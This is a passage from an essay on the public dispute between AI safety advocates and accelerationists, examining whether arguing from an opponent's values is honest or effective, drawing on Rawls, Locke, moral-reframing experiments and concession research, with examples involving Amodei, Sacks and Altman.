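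404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* attributes the statement's timing to Sacks's accusations, including that the company was producing "woke AI." A statement a company makes under attack is a poor test of whether its argument persuades, because a hostile listener can explain every sentence as a response to the pressure. Amodei also chose a difficult ally in Vance. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vance had earlier suggested that companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors.

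The appeals to patriotism did not stop the administration from blacklisting Anthropic a few months later, when the company refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, had opened with his belief in using AI to defend the United States, and pointed out that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. After the blacklisting, Amodei said he would tell President Trump that "we are patriotic Americans," and added that Anthropic had drawn its red lines because crossing them would be contrary to American values (Fortune, 2026). The administration did not accept that loyalty to the country could be a reason for the limits. But the dispute was about what the military could do with the models, so it doesn't show that patriotic arguments for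 safety rules fail.

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown. Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March and now co-chaired the president's science council, responded unexpectedly by telling Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the two companies could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. But he rejected the requests that came with the slowdown. He said companies should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel," and stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes.

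Here Sacks was arguing from values that accelerationists profess, including their dislike of cartels. His preference for liability overlaps with Buterin's. A safety advocate could accept liability and argue over its limits. It works only when a court can still award damages and the company can still pay them, and both conditions may fail after a large enough catastrophe. How large a catastrophe AI could cause is again a question of fact, and Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the worry about AI "is becoming a panic."

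Amodei tried again on November 30, 2026, with the second part of his essay, which begins with his early career as a biologist looking for treatments for major diseases. He argued that the size of the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and he rejected the image of its development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice." He described Anthropic's effort to make rivals copy its safety practices as a "Race to the Top" and compared it to Adam Smith's invisible hand. When job candidates chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and he says those companies then became much more interested in the practice.

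Accelerationists want cures, markets and an American lead, so these appeals are well chosen. But Amodei used them to introduce legislation, which accelerationists resist. According to VandeHei and Allen, he proposed mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside laboratories, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. His proposal would also let the government block training or releases. He said that only law could make every company comply.

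Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture." He said the requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, customized models that businesses use. The claim about costs is plausible. A $10 million audit would take 0.1 percent of a year's revenue at a company that brings in $10 billion, and all of it at one that brings in $10 million. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California does. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify.

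### When listeners distrust the speaker

In his reply, Sacks objects to the rules and distrusts Amodei's reasons for wanting them. Such distrust can make even an argument that fits the listener's values fail, because the listener must still decide whether to believe the speaker's factual claims.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is dangerous enough to need new laws, and then hears a company's chief executive say that it is. If the listener believes the executive would say so 80 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, the statement should raise the listener's estimate to about 47 percent. But if the listener thinks the executive wants to burden smaller rivals and would issue the same warning 80 percent of the time either way, the statement is not evidence that AI is that dangerous, and the estimate should stay at 10 percent.

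Matching the listener's values does not change that calculation, and it may make matters worse if the listener sees the choice of words as a tactic. In each of the four arguments above, the listener already holds some version of the value, but the factual claims come from the speaker. Distrust of the speaker therefore weakens those claims, which reframing does not change.

Facts that do not depend on the speaker's word should be less vulnerable to distrust. The account of the Hugging Face break-in worked in Engagious's dial tests where the executives' warnings had not. Independent evaluators could also help, but people can come to distrust them too. In the same September exchange, Sacks questioned the independence of METR, the organization that investigated the break-in.

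Some people who want strict rules for AI also distrust Amodei. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Tech Policy Press), Karpf (2026) agrees with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he does not want Amodei to decide how fast the industry should go. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (The New Republic), Noah (2026) wants regulation, but not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. These critics already accept much of Amodei's case, so an argument that better matched their values would add little.

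Lawmakers and officials in Washington have also come to see the leaders of AI companies in general as a political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review after the second essay, said that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic." Yet the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called for limits of their own within hours of the essay. Support from rival companies could suggest that the danger is real, since competitors seldom agree to restrain themselves, but anyone who already suspects a cartel would see it as evidence of one.

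Accelerationists face the same difficulty with safety advocates. Andreessen invests in technology companies for a living, so a safety advocate could dismiss his warning about preventable deaths as easily as Sacks dismisses Amodei's about catastrophe. Either warning could be sincere and still profit the speaker's company. A speaker's financial stake in an argument is a reason to check its factual claims with someone else, but it doesn't show that they are false.

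## Is it honest to argue from values you do not hold?

Even a speaker with no financial stake in an argument can seem untrustworthy if the reasons they give are not the ones that convinced them. A safety advocate who fears extinction and cares little about economic growth might tell an accelerationist that testing AI models would help growth. The accelerationist will probably assume that the advocate cares about growth too. The advocate would then have created a false belief without saying anything false.

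### The objection

Listeners use a speaker's reasons to judge what the speaker wants and what might change their mind. A speaker who gives reasons they do not hold misleads listeners about both. Suppose the accelerationist proves that testing would slow growth. The advocate will still want testing and will look for another argument, so the accelerationist has wasted effort refuting a reason that was never why the advocate wanted testing.

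The advocate also chose the appeal to growth because it would work on this listener, and might have appealed to patriotism or religion with someone else. That treats a person's convictions as a means of persuading them. The objection holds even if testing is a good policy, because the listener might have refused to support it if they had known why the advocate wanted it.

This objection does not apply to many reframed arguments, because the speaker holds the value too. Dario Amodei, for example, appeals to future cures, and he plainly wants them. If a speaker shares a value but gives it less weight than the listener does, they omit their main reason but do not give a false one.

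### Arguing from an opponent's premises

The phrase *argumentum ad hominem* now usually means a personal attack, but for centuries it meant an argument from the other person's own commitments. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* traces the idea to Aristotle, who distinguished absolute proof from proof relative to a particular person. In 1689 the philosopher John Locke described the method as pressing someone "with consequences drawn from his own principles or concessions."

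Hitchcock considers it legitimate to argue from principles the other person accepts, even when the speaker does not share them. The other person can accept the conclusion, withdraw a concession or challenge the reasoning. The speaker goes wrong only by claiming to have proved the conclusion to everyone, an error the logician Richard Whately identified in 1826.

Locke thought little of arguments from an opponent's own principles, because showing that someone is wrong does not show that the speaker is right, and people learn only from proofs about the matter itself. An accelerationist who dislikes concentrated power but opposes outside audits may be inconsistent, but that doesn't make audits a good idea. The accelerationist could also remove the inconsistency by deciding to worry less about concentrated power.

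Longaker's *The Unethical Ad Hominem* finds that Locke, in his public disputes over religious toleration, tolerated arguments from an opponent's concessions but objected to guilt by association. The Bull Moose Project's complaint about the staff and donors behind the Humans First campaign comes close to guilt by association, though it is fair to ask whether a campaign has hidden aims.

### Rawls and reasoning from conjecture

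In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), the political philosopher John Rawls held that citizens should justify basic laws to one another with reasons that people of any faith or philosophy could reasonably accept. Some people believe their own doctrine forbids them to live on those terms. Rawls allowed others to answer them from within that doctrine, which he called reasoning from conjecture, as long as they were open about what they were doing.

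A secular citizen might suggest to a religious one that tolerating other faiths respects the limits God sets to human liberty. The secular citizen claims only that a believer could consistently think so, not that God sets any limits. Rawls called this kind of argument conjecture and required it to be "sincere and not manipulative." Speakers must explain their intentions openly and say that they do not assert the premises. They should aim to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be their own.

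Rawls allowed people to argue from values they do not hold, which he called conjecture, but only to show others that they can accept a fair constitutional democracy. He did not count conjecture as public reasoning. A safety advocate who used it to win accelerationists' support for mandatory testing would still owe everyone else reasons that do not depend on accelerationist values, because the law would apply to everyone.

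*Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* defends a minority view among political philosophers that a law can be justified even if citizens accept it for different reasons. On that view, a safety advocate could support audits to prevent a catastrophe and an accelerationist could support them to disperse power, and neither would need to pretend to share the other's reason.

The legal scholar Micah Schwartzman developed Rawls's idea in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (2012) as a way to reason with at least some of the people who reject public reason. He responds to three objections: that the speaker is insincere, that the practice is a form of cultural imperialism, and that outsiders lack the authority to interpret other people's beliefs. The last objection could be raised against a safety advocate who tells Beff Jezos, the founder of e/acc, what Fisher's theorem implies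 for AI, because the advocate is claiming to understand e/acc better than he does.

### Three conditions, and two speakers

These defenses suggest three conditions for honest reframing:

- The conclusion follows from premises the listener actually holds.
- The speaker believes the factual claims.
- The speaker says whose premises they are and what they themselves want.

The condition about facts matters because the speaker disclaims only the values. The speaker still asserts everything else in the argument, and the listener may rely on it.

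Suppose a safety advocate offers an accelerationist this argument for testing powerful models before release:

- Value: AI should progress as far and as fast as possible.
- Fact: a serious accident would lead governments to halt AI development for ten years.
- Fact: testing would make such an accident less likely and would delay progress by three months in total.

Testing then speeds up progress if it lowers the chance of an accident by more than 2.5 percentage points, because three months is 2.5 percent of ten years. The argument meets the first condition if the advocate also claims a reduction that large.

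Two advocates could use this argument with different aims. One fears a catastrophe and would want testing even if it slowed AI down. The other privately wants a permanent ban and hopes the testing agency will eventually impose one.

| Condition | Advocate who wants testing | Advocate who wants a ban |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion follows from the listener's premises | Yes, if the reduction is large enough | Yes, on the same figures |
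| The speaker believes the factual claims | Yes | No, because they expect testing to lead to a permanent halt |
| The speaker is open about premises and aims | Yes, if they say "I mainly fear a catastrophe, but I think testing serves your goal too" | No |

The second advocate's secret is also relevant to the accelerationist's decision. Someone who values progress needs to know how likely a temporary rule is to become permanent, and its supporters' private plans are evidence about that.

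A third advocate, who is harder to judge, also wants a ban but thinks there is no chance of getting it, and sincerely believes that testing would speed up progress. Every factual claim this advocate makes is honest, and an accelerationist who checked them would reach the right answer. But openness about aims still matters, because few listeners can check claims about AI accidents themselves, so they rely partly on what they think the speaker is trying to do.

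*Motive Matters* gives a similar case from American politics, in which someone opposes affirmative action only because they dislike Black people. Reasonable people disagree about affirmative action, but this person is not reasoning in good faith with fellow citizens, even if their stated arguments are respectable.

The same conditions apply to accelerationists. An investor could tell safety advocates that careful companies must stay ahead of reckless ones. That would be dishonest if the investor thought all the companies equally reckless, or did not mention opposing all rules for them.

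AE Studio's pitch to Republicans is difficult to classify. If the company believed its claim that alignment need not slow progress, it met the second condition. But lawmakers would still have had good reason to want to know that most of the researchers it had surveyed favored a slowdown.

### Are people willing to use the other side's values?

Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla studied why some people refuse to send a reframed argument, as a minority did in Feinberg and Willer's 2015 research. They asked 249 American liberals who were concerned about the environment to imagine running a workshop for local conservatives who were less concerned. Each participant chose one of two opening messages that were nearly identical in content and length. One used liberal language and values, and the other used conservative ones, such as loyalty and purity.

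Seventy-three percent chose the conservative message. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they had chosen a message because it would work and how far because it matched their own beliefs. Each extra point for matching their beliefs raised the odds of having chosen the liberal message by 53 percent, while each extra point for effectiveness lowered those odds by 39 percent. Participants gave these ratings after choosing, so they may have been partly justifying a choice they had made for other reasons.

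They also rated how they would feel about using each message, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The positive feelings were feeling sincere, content and comfortable with oneself. The negative ones were feeling dishonest, impure and disgusted with oneself.

| Participants | Feelings | Liberal message | Conservative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 who chose the liberal message | Positive | 3.75 | 3.17 |
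| | Negative | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| 182 who chose the conservative message | Positive | 3.27 | 3.09 |
| | Negative | 1.16 | 1.28 |

Both groups felt somewhat better about the liberal message, including the people who had chosen not to use it. But negative feelings were close to the minimum throughout, so the conservative message caused most of these liberals only slight discomfort.

Some participants explained their choices in writing. One who chose the liberal message thought the patriotic one might work better in some communities, "but it felt too disingenuous." Others disliked the patriotism. But many preferred the liberal message because its tone seemed softer and less confrontational, and some of them thought conservatives would respond to it better. So the 27 percent who chose the liberal message include people who did not object to reframing.

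One person who chose the conservative message said that liberals can believe in such values too, which answers the charge of insincerity. Others chose it out of contempt, including one who wrote that conservatives "broadly do not care" about the suffering of the poor. People with this attitude treat their audience as the kind of target the objection describes. They are also likely to misjudge which premises their audience accepts, since conservatives do tend to value care.

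Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla acknowledge that 73 percent may be too high, because participants only imagined the workshop and never faced a conservative audience. Nobody in the study had built a career or a public reputation on the cause, as the leading figures in the AI dispute have. But people who identified strongly with environmentalists were about as willing to use the conservative message as those who did not, which suggests that commitment need not prevent reframing.

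### How listeners judge the speaker

Listeners may punish a speaker who appeals to values they do not hold, even if the speaker admits it. Two political philosophers, Stevens and Clayton, in *Further Thoughts on Talking to the Unreasonable*, distinguish being disingenuous from seeming so. They discuss outsiders who argue with religious believers from the believers' own faith, and give four reasons why an honest outsider may still fail:

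- Believers may think that someone with an openly political goal cannot read their texts without bias.
- An outsider who tells them what their faith really means can seem arrogant.
- Admitting to not sharing the faith can suggest that the outsider secretly thinks it foolish.
- Believers may not think an outsider knows the faith well enough to interpret it.

In *Conjecture and the Division of Justificatory Labour* (2018), Baldwin Wong argues that people who argue from values they do not hold can avoid seeming disingenuous by disclosing their own beliefs and being willing to change them. He concedes that disclosure may make the argument less persuasive. His main example is Bernie Sanders's speech to about 12,000 people at Liberty University, an evangelical Christian institution, in September 2015. Sanders quoted the Bible against economic inequality, but told the audience that he was not a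 theologian and that he disagreed with many of them about abortion.

According to Wong, Sanders's speech did not change most students' conservative views, but some appreciated his sincerity and a few became supporters. These reactions come from news reports quoting individual students, so they show only that an openly borrowed argument can win some respect. Stevens and Clayton add that the students would probably have suspected a Muslim or an atheist of more bias than Sanders, who is Jewish.

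Stevens and Clayton rely on reasoning and examples rather than experiments, and most experiments on moral reframing do not address the issue. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla point out that in Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer's study, the text about the patriotic Democrat also described those values as his own principles, so readers had reason to think he meant what he said. The study therefore did not test how they would judge a candidate known to have borrowed the values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla suspect that listeners would see such a speaker as deceitful unless he or she showed real respect for their concerns.

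Stevens and Clayton conclude that people who share the audience's faith should usually make the argument. AE Studio similarly recommended sending genuine conservatives to speak to Republicans. In the AI dispute, Vitalik Buterin can argue for caution from a love of technology that he actually holds. Insiders can still face suspicion, because members of a movement sometimes treat dissenters as traitors. Stevens and Clayton note that some Protestants denounce one another as false Christians.

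Advocates who cannot send someone who shares the audience's values must decide whether to disclose that they are arguing from values they do not hold. The tactic is hard to hide because the dispute takes place largely in public. AE Studio, for example, described its plan for persuading Republican lawmakers in an online post that their staff could have read.

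## Could symbolic concessions ease the dispute over AI?

In 2007 experiments by Ginges and colleagues, symbolic concessions calmed people who held an issue sacred, while people who felt strongly about it without holding it sacred softened when the deal included a material benefit. There is therefore little reason to expect symbolic concessions to do much in the AI dispute unless some people in it hold their position sacred and would not change it for any benefit.

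### Who holds a view of AI that nothing would change?

The closest evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, in which the psychologists Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues asked whether people who oppose AI have practical objections or think it is wrong in itself. They first measured moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024, using 69,890 headlines according to a summary reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*. Headlines about AI contained about as much moral language as those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Moral language in the AI headlines rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

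The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, 6 to 44 percent opposed it outright. Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, meaning they said their view would not change whatever the benefits or harms. Most also thought a little of the practice was as wrong as a lot, and that it would be wrong everywhere.

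Even a bare majority of opponents would be 22 percent of the public for the most opposed use of AI, but only 3 percent for the least opposed. Inzlicht, introducing the follow-up essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026), also stresses that people who moralize AI are a minority. An earlier version of the paper found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companionship and legal tools, but not for chatbots.

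People who condemned one use of AI tended to condemn the others, and a single underlying attitude explained their answers better than a separate attitude to each use. In Heterodox Academy's talk announcement, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Inzlicht describes this attitude as a conviction that using AI is "wrong, full stop." But a general distrust of technology companies could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't show that a moral conviction came first and the reasons followed.

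The researchers also invited some participants back, 75 or 573 days after the survey, for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 percent less. This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because people who refused AI gave up a benefit. It is still a correlation, and the task did not test whether people would refuse if the reward were much larger.

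None of this work concerned catastrophic risk. An illustrator who thinks AI art is wrong may have no opinion about superintelligence, and a safety researcher may use chatbots all day. The findings on consequence insensitivity describe only opponents of AI, so they don't show whether enthusiasts are equally immovable. Moralizers in the study usually gave practical reasons for their opposition, so an advocate can't identify an absolutist from their arguments.

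### Safety advocates and accelerationists who would refuse any trade

*Why (not) use AI?* (2025) distinguishes between cost-benefit reasoning about uses of AI, in which people weigh the possible outcomes, and rule-based reasoning, in which they treat an action as right or wrong in itself.

Many prominent safety advocates use cost-benefit reasoning. Amodei is bargaining when he grants that failing to build AI "deprives humanity of benefits," says how much extra time he wants and explains what researchers would do with it. Even the Future of Life Institute's call to ban superintelligence includes conditions for lifting the ban.

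A very high estimate of the danger is easy to mistake for a sacred value. Someone who thinks superintelligence will almost certainly kill everyone will reject every current plan to build it, but might accept one if the chance of disaster fell to one in a million. Someone who believes that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent would still refuse. Only the second person holds a sacred value, though Baron and Leshner's experiments suggest that some such refusals weaken when the risk becomes tiny.

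The accelerationist counterpart is someone who would oppose any limit on building AI even if unlimited development would probably kill everyone. Marc Andreessen's claim that preventable deaths are a form of murder depends on how many lives AI would save, although it sounds absolute. It would count against his position if AI killed more people than it saved.

Jezos and bayeslord have faith in the process of adaptation and claim no particular allegiance to biological life, so human extinction would not by itself refute their view. But they also fear stagnation, so evidence that an uncontrolled AI would end all further variety might still change their minds.

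Other accelerationists may treat freedom from government control as sacred. Constantin reports that David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, and that he objected only to an antitrust waiver and an approval process. Researchers who asked only about the speed of AI development could therefore miss the value that accelerationists refuse to trade.

Researchers could adapt the question that Sheikh and colleagues put to Palestinians. They could ask safety advocates whether it would be permissible, in extreme circumstances, to build a system with a small chance of causing human extinction. They could ask accelerationists whether a government could permissibly stop people from building a more powerful system in such circumstances. Nobody seems to have asked either camp, so the number of absolutists in each is unknown.

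### Concessions each side could make

Some gestures that might improve the mood of the AI dispute are not symbolic concessions, because they cost the giver nothing sacred.

| Possible gesture | What the giver would lose | What would stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates acknowledge that delay costs lives | The belief that caution harms nobody | The slowdown they ask for |
| Safety advocates admit that a past warning was wrong | Some of their reputation for foresight | The case for their current warnings |
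| Accelerationists recognize the refusal to risk extinction as a legitimate moral position | The belief that caution is itself the wrong | The speed they want |
| Accelerationists withdraw the language of enemies | A way of rallying supporters | Their opposition to regulation |

Acknowledging that delaying AI will lead to deaths fits the definition best, because preventing death is the value safety advocates appeal to most. They would need to accept some responsibility. Saying "Some people will die because of the delay we are asking for, and we will share the blame" is a much greater concession than saying "AI has many benefits." Accelerationists would hear their opponents recognize the deaths that worry them, and the length of the proposed slowdown would not change.

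Admitting that a warning was wrong probably works differently, because a reputation for foresight is valuable but seldom sacred. The main benefit would be to make the speaker's later warnings more credible. The distrustful listener in the earlier example put the chance that AI needs new laws at 10 percent and learned nothing from the warning, because the listener believed the speaker would give it 80 percent of the time whether or not laws were needed. If a retraction convinces the listener that the speaker would warn only 40 percent of the time when laws are not needed, and still 80 percent of the time when they are, the next warning should raise the estimate to about 18 percent.

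Accelerationists could recognize the refusal to risk extinction as legitimate, much as one side in some peace deals recognized the other's historic right. An accelerationist could say, "You are not hysterical to refuse a gamble with everyone's life, though I would take it." This would be a sharp change for anyone who calls the fear of AI a panic, as Sacks did in his interview with CBS News. It would be harder for Jezos and bayeslord, because they would have to grant that the survival of human beings in particular has moral weight.

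Withdrawing hostile language would be a smaller concession. Andreessen could drop the list of enemies from his manifesto without giving up any belief about technology, and safety advocates could disown Geoffrey Miller's description of AI developers as traitors. This might reduce anger, but Ginges and colleagues tested giving up sacred claims and recognizing the other side's, so their results don't show how much withdrawing an insult would help.

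Researchers could test the stronger gestures with the three-version design of the 2007 experiments, using a policy that each camp opposes.

| Participants | Policy | Added material benefit | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Governments slow the most powerful AI models for one year | Governments compensate companies and researchers for the lost year | Leading safety organizations declare that the delay will cost lives and accept a share of the blame |
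| Safety advocates | Companies develop AI at any pace they choose | Every household receives $1,000 a year from AI profits | Leading AI investors declare that refusing to risk extinction is a serious moral position, and withdraw the charge of murder |

If the pattern in the West Bank and Gaza carried over, the payments would anger absolutists and calm everyone else, while the declarations would calm absolutists. Finding enough absolutists to test this would be difficult. If one accelerationist in ten were an absolutist and each of the three versions needed 100 absolutist readers, researchers would have to recruit 3,000 accelerationists. They could get useful results from a smaller study by first measuring what share of accelerationists are absolutists.

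### Gestures that leaders have already made

Nobody has yet made a concession as stark as those in the proposed test. The nearest examples come from the heads of AI companies.

*Machines of Loving Grace*, which Amodei published in October 2024, describes at length how much good AI could do. He rejected the label "doomer" and wrote that most people underestimate "just how radical the upside of AI could be." He said he concentrates on the risks because they stand between humanity and a good future. An accelerationist could read this as respect for their hopes. But Amodei already shared those hopes and ran a company trying to fulfill them, so he gave up nothing sacred by writing the essay.

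The essay also won Amodei little lasting credit with critics of regulation. A year later Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, and in September 2026 Amodei wrote that the company's support for regulation still brought accusations of "doomerism." The criticism might have been harsher without the essay, and nobody measured what ordinary accelerationists thought of it.

Amodei followed it in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page warning that superhuman AI could do civilization-level damage. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable." He also distanced himself from more pessimistic safety advocates. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, called much of the essay good and thought slightly better of Anthropic for it, but had objections. In the discussion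 of his review on the forum LessWrong, a reader complained that Amodei had dismissed as a "hidden assumption" the idea that a powerful AI would relentlessly pursue a narrow goal, which safety researchers regard as a carefully argued conclusion.

Criticizing one's own allies mostly hurts those allies, even if it looks like a concession to the other side, and they may then be less willing to let the critic make a real concession on their behalf. Amodei's remark that the 2023 call for a pause made little sense at the time has the same problem. He had not made that call, so he was correcting other people's warning rather than retracting his own.

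Sam Altman, on the other side of the dispute, came closer to a concession. In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that hours later, Altman posted a photograph of his husband and toddler in the hope of dissuading the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric and tactics. The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home* reports that in the same post he admitted past mistakes and compared the industry's power struggles to the "Ring of Power."

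In Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Casey Newton sympathized with Altman over the attack and agreed with much of the post, including the line that democracy must remain more powerful than companies. But he found the call for calm unconvincing because OpenAI had used its resources to resist democratic oversight. It lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed, and to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for some serious harms. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor, but readers can check the lobbying independently.

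Altman had also recognized the danger before. Newton quotes a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The same recognition would mean more from someone who had spent years denying the danger. Withdrawing OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill would have been a more convincing gesture, although it would also have been a practical change, not just a symbolic concession.

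It is harder to find clear retractions of the kind in the table, in which a leading advocate names a past warning or accusation and says it was wrong. People in both camps have strong reasons to avoid making them.

### How the AI dispute differs from a peace negotiation

No one could apologize on behalf of either AI camp, as a government could for Israel, and a person who speaks for one organization can't make commitments for anyone outside it.

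The attack on Altman's house shows how little control an organization has over people who share its cause. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, said the suspect had no role in the group. According to Fortune, he had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages, one of which was flagged as "ambiguous." PauseAI could disown him, but it could not promise that no other opponent of AI would turn to violence. A peaceful group also gives up nothing it holds sacred when it rejects violence, so the statement was a reassurance rather than a concession.

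Executives at one company may send conflicting messages. In the same newsletter, Ella Markianos of Platformer reported that Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, had told staff in a memo that Anthropic's story was "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Staff at Anthropic therefore had little reason to take Altman's appeal as the view of his company. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, replied to the memo that the company's leaders should stop caricaturing Anthropic because this encourages tribalism when companies need to cooperate on safety.

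Opponents can also use an admission against the side that makes it. The peace deals in the experiments fixed the borders and the fate of the refugees, so a side that recognized the other's claim knew what it would still keep. The AI dispute has no such settlement. If a safety organization said that a slowdown would lead to deaths, its opponents could quote the sentence in later debates without conceding anything in return.

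Something similar happened when Amodei and others said in September 2026 that the industry was moving too fast. Sacks replied that companies with that worry could simply stop. Bolt (2026) reported this on the conservative site Townhall in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, under a headline about the companies not needing Washington's permission. The reply turned the admission into an argument against the laws that Amodei wanted. It is weaker than it sounds, because a company that slows down alone may only give a rival the lead, but it is short and easy to repeat.

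Both sides could reduce this danger by agreeing on paired statements and publishing them together, as the Israeli and Palestinian leaders considered doing in 2007. A safety organization might acknowledge the deaths that delaying AI would cause on the same day that a prominent accelerationist acknowledged that refusing to risk extinction is legitimate. The statements would bind only the people who signed them, but an opponent who quoted one would have to explain why the other did not count.

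Commercial interests create a further difficulty because they are not sacred values. The owners of an AI company may oppose a rule because it would reduce their profits. They would presumably accept compensation, an exemption or a later deadline, but an apology would not help them. Commercial interests also affect how listeners judge a concession. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and observes that he was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf notes elsewhere that the company was then boasting of a $30 trillion potential market.

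Delaying the share sale would have shown that Amodei was sincere, because Anthropic would have lost income. It would have been a costly signal rather than a symbolic concession, since the company would not have given up a sacred value.

Anthropic made one commitment without waiting for anyone else. It promised outside evaluators continuing access to its work, similar to what employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The commitment did not satisfy Sacks, who opposed new rules, or Karpf, who wanted stronger ones. Sacks questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example. Karpf objected that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

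People who own no shares in AI companies would face less of this suspicion. A university researcher who signed the 2023 call for a pause could admit that delay has downsides, and an engineer who supports e/acc could acknowledge the fear of extinction, without anyone suspecting a plan to burden smaller competitors. But fewer people would notice these concessions, and the better-known figures in each camp could ignore them.

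## Does matching values open an exchange or only win agreement?

A concession may leave an opponent less angry, and a reframed argument may win their support for a policy, even if the two sides never reason with each other. Researchers who study moral reframing have mostly measured agreement, so their experiments offer little evidence about whether the technique can start an exchange.

### What the experiments measured

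In nearly all the reframing experiments, people read one text and then rated a policy or a candidate. The message tests on AI with American voters worked in much the same way. Goldwert and colleagues also counted donations and letters to representatives, and Selterman and colleagues also tested whether students could recognize a reframed argument. But in each case the reader could not reply, and nobody checked whether the writer had learned anything from the reader.

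In their 2019 review, Feinberg and Willer recommend moral reframing as an alternative to compromise, because it can build support for a policy without weakening the policy. They also suggest it might reduce hostility between rivals, but leave that for future research.

A study of exchange would have to follow both people in a conversation and measure different things:

- **Understanding.** Each person writes the other side's case, and people who really hold that view try to tell the imitation from genuine statements. If they are right only about half the time, the writer understands the view well.
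- **Movement on both sides.** Researchers record the opinions of the person who started the conversation as well as those of the listener.
- **Openness to evidence.** Each person says beforehand what would change their mind, and researchers check whether it does.
- **Compromise.** Each person says what they would accept in a deal with someone who disagrees.

The Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk came closest to this. Its participants summarized each other's views and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds, but the project did not match arguments to values.

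Agreement and openness to discussion can move in opposite directions. Suppose a safety advocate persuades an accelerationist that outside audits protect freedom. An ordinary reframing experiment would count this as a success, even if the accelerationist now saw everyone who opposes audits as an enemy of freedom and refused to discuss the details with them.

### Moral arguments can harden the people they persuade

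Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, tested for this side effect in three experiments with American adults. The experiments covered police surveillance technology and companies' hiring algorithms, topics close to AI policy.

In the first two experiments, participants read a neutral description of the technology and gave their opinion. About a week later, they read either the same description or a version with added arguments against the technology. The moral versions described it as harmful, biased or a violation of freedom, and the practical version as expensive and inefficient. Participants then rated their support for the technology and their moral conviction, meaning how much they based their view on beliefs about right and wrong. The third experiment took place in a single session.

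The table shows the difference in scores between readers of each text and readers of the neutral description, in standard deviations. If the difference is 0.2, a random reader of the text would score higher than a random reader of the neutral description about 56 times in 100. If it is 0.5, that would happen about 64 times in 100.

| Experiment | Text | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
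|---|---|---|---|
| Crime surveillance (2,151 people) | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Cost and feasibility | −0.43 | −0.10 (could be chance) |
| Hiring algorithm (1,590 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Cost and feasibility | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring algorithm (1,015 people) | Harm and fairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| | Cost and feasibility | −0.67 | −0.20 |

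The moral and practical texts turned people against the technology by about the same amount. But the moral texts made people see the issue more as a matter of right and wrong, and the practical ones made them see it less that way. Readers of the moral texts also reported more anger and disgust, which may explain part of the change.

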